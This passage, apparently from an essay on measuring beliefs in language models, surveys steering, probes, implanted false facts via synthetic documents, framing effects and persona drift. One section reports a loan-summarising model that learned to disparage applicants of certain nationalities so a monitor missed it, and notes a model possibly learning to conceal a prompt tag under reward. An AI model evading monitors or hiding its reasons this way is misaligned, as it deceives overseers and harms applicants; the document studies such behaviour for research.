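To test for use, an investigator can alter the activations while the model works. Let *u* be the truth direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* the list of activations. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives *u*·*h*, the position along that direction. To move the activations to a new position *t* and leave everything else alone, he replaces *h* with

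*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *u*·*h*)*u*

If the position is 2 and false statements usually lie at −1, he subtracts 3*u*. He should also try an equally large change in a random direction, since any large enough change can alter an answer.

The table shows what might happen if he pushes the kidney model towards "this patient has kidney disease".

| What changes | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The reported risk, the recommendation and the blood results it expects all change to fit | One estimate lies behind all three |
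| Only the reported risk changes | He has altered the number it was about to give |
| It recommends more tests for every patient | He has changed how ready it is to test |
| It says yes to everything, including whether the patient is healthy | He has found a bias towards "yes" |
| Nothing changes, though a probe registers the new value | The model doesn't use this representation at this layer, or has another copy |

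The second row describes a real difficulty. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes that a model's representation of what state the world is in can overlap with its prediction of the next word. Changing the representation may therefore affect the output only because it also changes the prediction. To guard against this, the researchers also changed the belief in a direction that did not affect the predicted words, and found that this still had a distinctive effect on the model's internal representations.

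Other experiments have found effects on decisions, though often modest ones. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened the representation of a belief that a model had not acted on. The model's preference shifted in the expected direction significantly more often than chance, but a shift counted as a success even if the model still made the same choice.

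*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving around a simple grid. When an agent moved badly, its activations sometimes contained readable information that would have helped it. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly affected its next move, much more than editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive it would be. If a model reasons in writing before it decides, an investigator may therefore learn more by editing that reasoning than by editing the activations.

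### How far an implanted fact spreads

Researchers can also give a model a new belief and see which of its responses reflect it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then set tasks that depended on a fact but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget (ovens wear out faster at higher temperatures). They also had a second model argue against the fact over several turns.

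One study compared three ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. Directly editing the weights worked badly, and often changed one consequence of the fact but not the others. Putting the fact in a persuasive prompt affected the model's code and estimates, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. The most durable method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true. After this training, models defended plausible falsehoods in debate and cited details from the invented world.

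The method worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. On Marley-Payne's view, the model might believe one thing relative to solving problems and another relative to criticising. The scoring may also have made some beliefs look more settled than they were, because Slocum and colleagues left out answers that fitted neither the false fact nor the true one.

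Surprisingly, they found that a standard truth probe generally classified the implanted fact as true and the real fact as false in both the prompted and the trained models. Yet only the prompted models gave way under pressure. In those models, the probe may have been registering what was true *according to the prompt*.

Slocum and colleagues then trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, including true facts implanted in the same way. They detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. But detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. One such probe was partly responding to how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

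Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the deeper belief that training produces. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new falsehood in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. The rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, though the model was still easier to argue out of a fact than a model trained on that fact alone.

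They also used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. In the original model, but not the trained one, these words appeared much more often when the tag contained a falsehood than when there was no fact. This seems to conflict with the results from Slocum and colleagues' truth probe, which classified prompted falsehoods as true. The models and prompts were different, so both instruments may have been working properly. But an investigator who used only one of them could have reached the wrong conclusion about the other model.

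In a further experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. The rate rose again, but they warn that the model may have learned only not to mention the tag. A good score on a measure of belief is weaker evidence once training has targeted that measure. They didn't train against the lens, so its results are more informative, though the lens can also miss things.

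### Budding's case for tacit knowledge

Edited facts are also the main evidence in a philosophical argument about Davies's causal test. Davies denied that ordinary neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can, and that some probably do.

Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do. The network must pass the causal test, meaning that one mechanism handles every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. And these questions must share some physical property that triggers the mechanism. Davies thought networks fail the last condition because they represent a word differently in each context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the two won't necessarily trigger the same mechanism.

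Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. A language model turns words into lists of numbers, and similar meanings get similar lists. If "the Eiffel Tower is in" and "to see the Eiffel Tower, go to" get similar lists, the model can treat them alike. This is a reasonable change to the condition, but a network could still process two similar lists differently, so similarity doesn't guarantee a common cause. The argument therefore depends on the evidence for a common cause.

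Budding draws on work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in an early language model called GPT-J in 2022. They first disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the correct location of the Eiffel Tower, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought back the answer. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then rewrote the weights of one module so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the new answer to paraphrases of the question, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same.

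That is roughly the pattern one would expect if the model had a separate state for each fact, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought their small networks lacked. Budding calls the evidence preliminary because some edits failed to spread and others affected unrelated answers. Budding also reports a more serious difficulty: in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place Meng's method had identified.

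Hase's finding weakens the argument more than Budding allows. An edit that changes the model's answers in every case doesn't show that a single state produced them all before, because the edit may create a common cause where the model previously had several separate ones. The same is true of a doctor whose judgements all change after she is simply told that itching is a poor sign. A better test would be to disable the part that the model already uses to answer one question about the Eiffel Tower, without writing anything in its place, and see whether the model also fails on paraphrases of the question.

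Even if the model passed, this would be evidence of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, not of belief. Budding sets aside the question of belief. An edit may change the model's answer to every paraphrase of a question and still have little effect on its other conclusions. Direct editing did poorly in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that this is common, although they used a newer editing method and more complicated facts. By Stich's criteria, an edit that affects only the answers to paraphrases seems to have produced a subdoxastic state rather than a belief.

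### Whose belief it is

A model that reads about people also has to keep track of what *they* believe. If a capable model is told that Anna believes a red cup is blue, it answers "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it is. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the parts of the activations responsible for this in several models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

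They found a small part of the model that holds a colour, which they call the value slot. When they copied its contents from a passage about a red cup into one about a blue cup, the model's answer changed from "blue" to "red". Beliefs and facts do not seem to have separate slots, because the slot they found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real cup, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect.

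A different part, at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call the router, selects which colour the model reports. They took a question about someone's belief in another passage, with a different object and colour, and copied the router's contents from it into a question that the model would have answered with the real colour. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never the colour from the other passage. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

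A probe could still classify the colour as believed or real from the activations at the colour word, and in one model it did so perfectly in layers 1 to 28. But the slot that controlled the answer from that position did not distinguish between the two. An investigator who relied on the probe would have looked for the difference between belief and reality in the wrong place.

An investigator could also mistake someone else's belief for the model's. Suppose a patient's file records that a nurse suspects kidney disease, and a probe finds "kidney disease" in the model's activations. The activations may represent the model's own belief about the patient or only the nurse's. To find out which, the investigator can change the representation, then ask the model what the nurse suspects and whether the patient needs a test. If only the answer about the nurse changes, the representation encoded her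 belief rather than the model's.

Even the model's answer about the real cup may not reveal a belief of its own. Steele and colleagues' passages state the real colour, so the model only has to report what the text presents as fact. The researchers take no position on whether any of these representations are beliefs. For the kidney model, the investigator would need files in which the nurse suspects one condition, the recorded diagnosis is another, and the test results indicate a third. He could then see which of the three the representation follows, and whether changing the representation alters what the model recommends.

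## Recognising when there is no stable belief to infer

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, an American election study interviewed the same people and repeated many of its questions. The political scientist Philip Converse noticed that they often changed sides. Tom Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reviews his findings and the long dispute that followed. On questions of policy, the correlation between answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means the earlier answer doesn't help in guessing the later one and 1 means the two line up perfectly.

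Converse gave two reasons to doubt that people had been changing their minds. First, the percentages on each side of an issue hardly moved, so almost equal numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction. Second, answers four years apart were typically as closely related as answers two years apart. If opinions had been shifting gradually, they should have shifted further in four years.

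In 1964 Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on many issues. He proposed that some people hold a fixed view and give it every time, while everyone else answers more or less at random, to hide their ignorance or oblige the interviewer. This model fitted the answers to a question about government's role in housing and electric power almost perfectly. In the most extreme case, the guessers made up as much as 80% of the public.

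Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to vague questions rather than to a lack of stable views. Someone with a definite view may answer a vague question differently on different days, because she has to decide each time what it means and which of the available answers comes closest. Achen estimated that this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data.

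### Two explanations of one correlation

Suppose people answer the same yes-or-no question in two interviews, and the answers split evenly each time. If Converse is right, perhaps 40% of people hold fixed views and the rest answer at random. The first group gives the same answer both times and the second group's answers are uncorrelated, so the overall correlation is 0.4. If Achen is right, perhaps everyone holds a fixed view but answers in line with it only 82% of the time. The correlation between a person's view and their answer is then 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Since this error affects both interviews, the correlation between them is 0.64², or about 0.41. Either way, about 70% of people give the same answer twice.

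A third interview doesn't help in this example. Converse reasoned that anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews must be guessing, so her second answer should be no guide to her third. But Achen's account predicts the same thing. A woman who says yes and then no has answered once in line with her view and once against it, and nothing shows which was which, so her next answer is equally likely to be either. (Real answers seldom split exactly evenly, so Converse's own test may have been a little more informative than this.)

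The accounts come apart when an investigator asks each person many times. With ten independent answers from each, they predict the following:

| How a person's ten answers divide | 40% have fixed views, the rest guess | Everyone has a view and gives it 82% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten the same | 40% of people | 14% |
| Seven, eight or nine the same | 21% | 77% |
| Five or six the same | 39% | 9% |

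Real populations probably don't fit either column neatly. Smith thinks opinions lie on a continuum, which Converse's division into two groups obscures. Some people have never heard of an issue, some understand it but don't care, and some sincerely form an opinion when the interviewer raises it. Zaller and Feldman (1992) suggest that most people are conflicted about most political issues and answer from whatever comes to mind at the time. A man asked about public housing might think of his daughter's rent in March and of his tax bill in June. His ten answers could split six to four even though he never guessed. Schwitzgebel's description of in-between belief would fit him quite well.

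The dispute remains unresolved. The trade publication PPC Land reports on a Harvard study that tested both explanations and found both inadequate. The study found that people change their answers at almost the same rate as in a 1948 study in Elmira, New York, where very roughly 22% of participants changed their reported choice of candidate within a month. Survey writers have had about 75 years to improve their questions since then, so I doubt that vague questions are the whole explanation.

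### Asking a model a hundred times

An investigator can ask a language model the same question a hundred times, each in a fresh context window, whereas few people would sit through it ten times. He should also vary the wording. For example, he might ask whether a patient needs a kidney test in four different wordings, 25 times each, and get a yes 80 times.

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same yes-or-no question 100 times, 25 times in each of four wordings, and it says yes 80 times. It might have said yes 20 times to each wording, in which case its answers vary by chance but it usually says yes however the question is worded. Or it might have said yes every time to three of the wordings and only five times to the fourth. The total is still 80, but whether the model usually says yes now depends on the wording. If the researcher had used only one of the first three wordings, he would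 have reported perfect stability.

An even split could mean that the model has no view or that it has a settled degree of belief of 0.5. To find out which, he can offer it two bets on the patient. One gains 3 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if the patient is healthy, and the other reverses these payoffs. At a degree of belief of 0.5, each bet has an expected gain of 1 point, so a model that is settled on 0.5 and acts to gain points should accept both nearly every time. If it accepts each about half the time, it probably isn't acting on a settled 0.5, though he should first check that it can work out the payoffs.

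### Beliefs made up on the spot

Nick Chater, a psychologist, goes much further than Converse. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that none of us has a hidden store of beliefs and motives. When someone asks about them, he says, we make up an answer on the spot, so quickly and fluently that it feels like looking one up. He compares explaining ourselves to explaining a character in a novel. Readers can argue about what Anna Karenina really wanted, but there is nothing to discover beyond what Tolstoy wrote.

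Some of his best evidence comes from experiments by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Then, by sleight of hand, they gave each person the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons. Sometimes these reasons could only have applied to the face they had rejected, such as a liking for earrings that the woman they originally chose wasn't wearing.

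Chater accepts that people are fairly consistent. He explains this by precedent, since we remember some of what we have said and done and tend to carry on in the same way.

I think the best reply is that an answer can be both improvised and stable. A woman who has never considered whether her dentist has walked on the moon must produce her answer when she is asked. But she would also say no tomorrow, however the question was worded, and she would be astonished to see his photograph in a museum of space travel. On a dispositional or interpretationist account, a belief doesn't have to be a stored entry, and she believed he hadn't walked on the moon before anybody asked.

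Improvisation also can't explain why people are so often right. The patients the doctor tests for kidney disease turn out to have it far more often than those she doesn't test, so something lasting in her must respond to signs of the disease, whatever she is thinking when she sees them. The woman who lifts her foot at the uneven stair was doing so long before anyone asked her about it.

Chater's evidence counts more against the reasons people give for their conduct than against the commitments behind it. It is strongest where people have had little cause to form a view, as with strangers' faces seen for a few seconds. He may well be right that the man who says there is a 40% chance his cousin will remarry has no stable belief behind the number. An investigator can test for a stable belief in each case by checking whether a person's improvised answers stay the same and whether they fit what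 she was already doing.

### Wording that should make no difference

If rewording a question changes the answer but not the substance of the question, the investigator should look at many cases before deciding what went wrong. Suppose a model gives three patients risks of 10%, 30% and 60% under one wording, and 20%, 45% and 75% under another. The patients stay in the same order, so the model could hold one belief about each patient, with the second wording raising all the numbers. If the second set were 45%, 20% and 30%, the wording would have changed which patient looks most at risk, and rescaling the numbers could not reconcile the two sets.

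Smolin and Wilder made their three framings exactly equivalent. Whether a question offers a bet at *r* to 1 or makes a missed case *r* times as bad as a needless screening, the threshold for screening is

*t* = 1 / (*r* + 1)

They used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Reluctance to bet and other framing effects appeared in the weaker models but were largely absent in the strongest. Before Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained their small models, even mentioning payoffs shifted the probabilities the models stated.

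Some differences in wording that look irrelevant carry information. Someone who hears "Could this patient safely go without a test?" may infer that the questioner has reason to think so. To check whether the model is treating the phrasing as evidence, the investigator could show it both versions of the question and say that he chose between them by tossing a coin. If its answers no longer differ with the wording, the model was drawing a reasonable inference from his choice of words. If they still differ, he has a stronger case for attributing the difference to instability.

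Smolin and Wilder don't claim that every framing effect is a mistake, since a model that is reluctant to bet may have a stable belief but dislike risk.

### When nobody knows what the agent wants

The trade-off between belief and desire is worst when an investigator has no idea what the agent wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss this problem for tools meant to detect when an AI system is deliberately causing a false belief to achieve something. To test such a tool, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

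Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications for another instance of itself, which decided each application from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor missed it. The model may have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it may only have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about certain people, without representing anything about the monitor. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say that someone would have to investigate.

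One test comes from research on animals. A dog whines at the door, its owner lets it out, and it starts to play. It might have wanted her to believe that it needed the toilet, or it might have learned only that whining gets the door open. To find out which, we can watch what the dog does when she is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining anyway, it probably isn't keeping track of what she believes. A poker player, by contrast, will stop bluffing once he realises that his opponent has seen his cards.

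The investigator could tell the loan model that the monitor is off, or that the second instance will see each applicant's nationality anyway. The model should then write as before if its critical language was a reflex, but it no longer needs that language if it was hiding its reasons.

This assumes that the model believes what he tells it. A model that suspects a trick might go on concealing its reasons, and he would mistake an elaborate aim for a simple habit. Before he can test for the aim, he has to establish at least one belief, that the monitor is off. He could start by asking the model to predict which summaries the monitor will flag, in a setting where it gains nothing by pretending. It's also safer to try several changes of this kind, since a reflex that fits one of them by chance is unlikely to fit them all.

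### Playing a part, lying and changing one's mind

An investigator can usually distinguish what a doctor says from what she does. She can say anything about kidney disease, but testing for it takes a blood sample, money and time. Most of what a language model does is write, so its sincere advice, its lies and its fiction all reach the investigator as text.

Researchers who want examples of deception have often put a model in a fictional scenario, because it was hard to get the usual helpful assistant to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario intends to mislead somebody or takes the prompt as an instruction to play a deceitful character. They also show that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be honestly reporting what it now takes to be true.

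Suppose a prompt introduces the model as Dr Hale, who thinks doctors worry far too much about kidneys, and the model then tells a diabetic patient with frothy urine to go home. The investigator can step outside the story in the same conversation and ask what a real person with these symptoms should do. If the model was acting, it should give the same advice it gives in a new conversation. If the prompt changed its belief, Dr Hale's opinion should also affect answers unrelated to the story, such as an estimate of how many kidney test kits a clinic should order.

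A lying model might keep up the lie in both cases. An investigator would then have to change what the model could gain, or give it a task in which only the truth is useful, such as choosing which of two patients' results to open for a prize. Some researchers try to avoid questions about aims by looking for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them, but they still have to find out what the model believes.

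Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence that roles can be shallow or deep. In one study, models that convincingly played historical figures mostly kept their usual internal representations of what is true. Those representations changed more with "emergent misalignment", where training on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated contexts. In another study, an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. It therefore seems useful to test a role's depth with a request that the character would accept and the assistant would refuse.

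### Questions that create their own answers

A survey question may produce an opinion the respondent didn't hold before. In a 1978 American survey, 4.7% of people asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative said they didn't know. When the question explicitly offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4% chose it. Smith's review also describes a study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which between 14% and 47% of the people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it.

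So the investigator should make it easy to have no opinion. He can also ask about something that doesn't exist. Suppose he adds an invented blood marker, "serum orvaline", to the patients' files and asks a model how much a reading of 40 raises the risk of kidney disease. If it says 15 percentage points, his question has created the weight. He can confirm this by changing the reading in windows where he asks only for a decision. If the model recommends the same patients for testing whether the reading is 4 or 40, it had no commitment about orvaline for him to find. (He shouldn't mark the reading as abnormal, because an abnormal result is some reason to worry whatever it measures.)

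An answer of "don't know" needs the same check, because an agent that can't say how it weighs age and blood pressure may still weigh them consistently.

### Model, instance or persona

A model that reasons before it answers may form its opinion while reasoning. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and DeepSeek 3.2. They asked each model to think about a case, such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without telling it to settle on a number. They sampled five separate passages of reasoning for each case, then returned to the end of each passage several times to ask for a probability. This gave 750 answers per model in each subject.

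Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different ones, which would not be the case if the reasoning made no difference. For example, the answers after the five passages might average 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, with the answers after any one passage typically lying about 7 points from its average. The variance between passages would then be 50 and the variance within them about 49, so the choice of passage would explain roughly half of the total. Smolin and Wilder typically found a share of about that size.

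Someone who averaged all 25 answers in this example would report a belief of 30%. That describes the instances with the middle passage well enough, but the instances at either end are 10 points away. The share alone doesn't show how much this matters. If every answer lay between 28% and 32%, half of the variation would be too little to worry about, and one could safely attribute a belief of 30% to the model.

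They also asked the model all sixteen of their questions after each passage. An observer could partly predict the answers after one passage from the answers after another, so instances of the same model do tend to share beliefs. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the observer used answers that followed the same passage. Neither model was among the strongest in the study, and a stronger one might reach the same conclusion however its reasoning went.

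Philosophers have asked more generally what a language model's beliefs would belong to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers holds that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation, with "quasi-beliefs" of its own, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model because it is an abstract function that needn't be running anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

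Sometimes a service switches from one model to another in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers would say that the user is still talking to the same entity, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think that a new one has taken over. In an experiment they describe, a Claude model that had to write a line rhyming with "grab it" represented "rabbit" before it began the line. If a different model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. So an investigator shouldn't assume that a belief measured before such a switch is still there afterwards, even though the transcript is unbroken.

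Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the belief belongs to a *persona*, a stable character with its own values and traits, such as the helpful assistant. They cite work in which the same direction in a model's activations represented a preference for creative writing when the model was the assistant, and for phishing emails when it had taken on a malicious persona. One difficulty is that if two users tell two instances of a persona incompatible things about last week's news, the persona seems to believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that people also believe different things at different times, because they have had different experiences, and that a persona may be spread over conversations as a person is spread over time.

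*The Artificial Self* (2026) treats the instance, the model and the persona as equally coherent boundaries for an AI's identity. Investigators can leave the choice among them open if they specify how widely each belief holds, which they can test.

| If the belief belongs to the | It should also show | It should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model | In fresh windows, whatever character the model adopts | Only if further training removes it |
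| Instance | Later in the same conversation | In a fresh window |
| Persona | In any conversation where the model adopts that character | When the character changes, even partway through a conversation |

The kidney model probably believes that diabetes damages the kidneys, but only the instance with this patient's file believes that his brother had kidney disease. If the model thinks that most tests are a waste of money, but only when it is playing Dr Hale, that belief belongs to the character.

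### Drift and reasonable change

A long conversation can move a model from one character to another without anyone asking it to. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters. The main difference in the models' activations was between the usual assistant and figures such as ghosts and sages. The researchers then followed one model through a conversation that kept turning its attention to its own experience. It moved steadily away from the assistant and began to claim that it was conscious. When the researchers limited how far its activations could move, it no longer made such claims.

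Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment with Qwen3 32B. They gave it a conversation of this kind, then altered the activations stored from its earlier replies without changing the text. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a language model all ten times after. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a model's current character comes partly from the stored activations of its own earlier replies. Those replies may therefore help to keep a conversation drifting once it has started to drift.

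A conversation can also change a model's opinion for good reasons. Suppose the kidney model's estimate of a patient's chance of disease rises from 20% to 60% over a long exchange that includes a positive urine test. To find out how much of the rise the test explains, the investigator can put the patient's file and the test result in a new conversation. If the estimate there is also 60%, the test result is enough to explain the whole rise. If it is 35%, the other 25 points came from something else in the original conversation.

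He can also withdraw the evidence by telling the model that the urine test belonged to a different patient. If the model's opinion rested on the test, it should fall back towards 20%. If it stays at 60%, either the model has found another reason or the conversation has swayed it, and in the second case the change probably isn't learning. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which researchers found it hard to steer a model back after a conversation had led it into a malicious persona.

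It also helps to know when the change happened. Zaller and Feldman point out that two measurements can't distinguish systematic change from random fluctuation, and that it took surveys with three and five waves to suggest that nearly all the instability in people's answers was random. With a language model, the investigator can copy the conversation as it stood after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 messages, and ask each copy for the probability several times. Because the investigator questions only the copies, the questions can't affect the original conversation.

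If the estimates go up and down with no pattern, they are noise. If they jump when the urine result arrives and then stay level, the model has probably learned something. A slow climb through messages that contain no evidence looks like drift.

The doctor gives him only one conversation, and she will remember every question he asks. He should therefore decide in advance which findings would be good reasons for her to change her mind, and ask other doctors how much each finding should change her view. Otherwise he can always find something in a month of clinics that seems to justify whatever she says at the end of the month.
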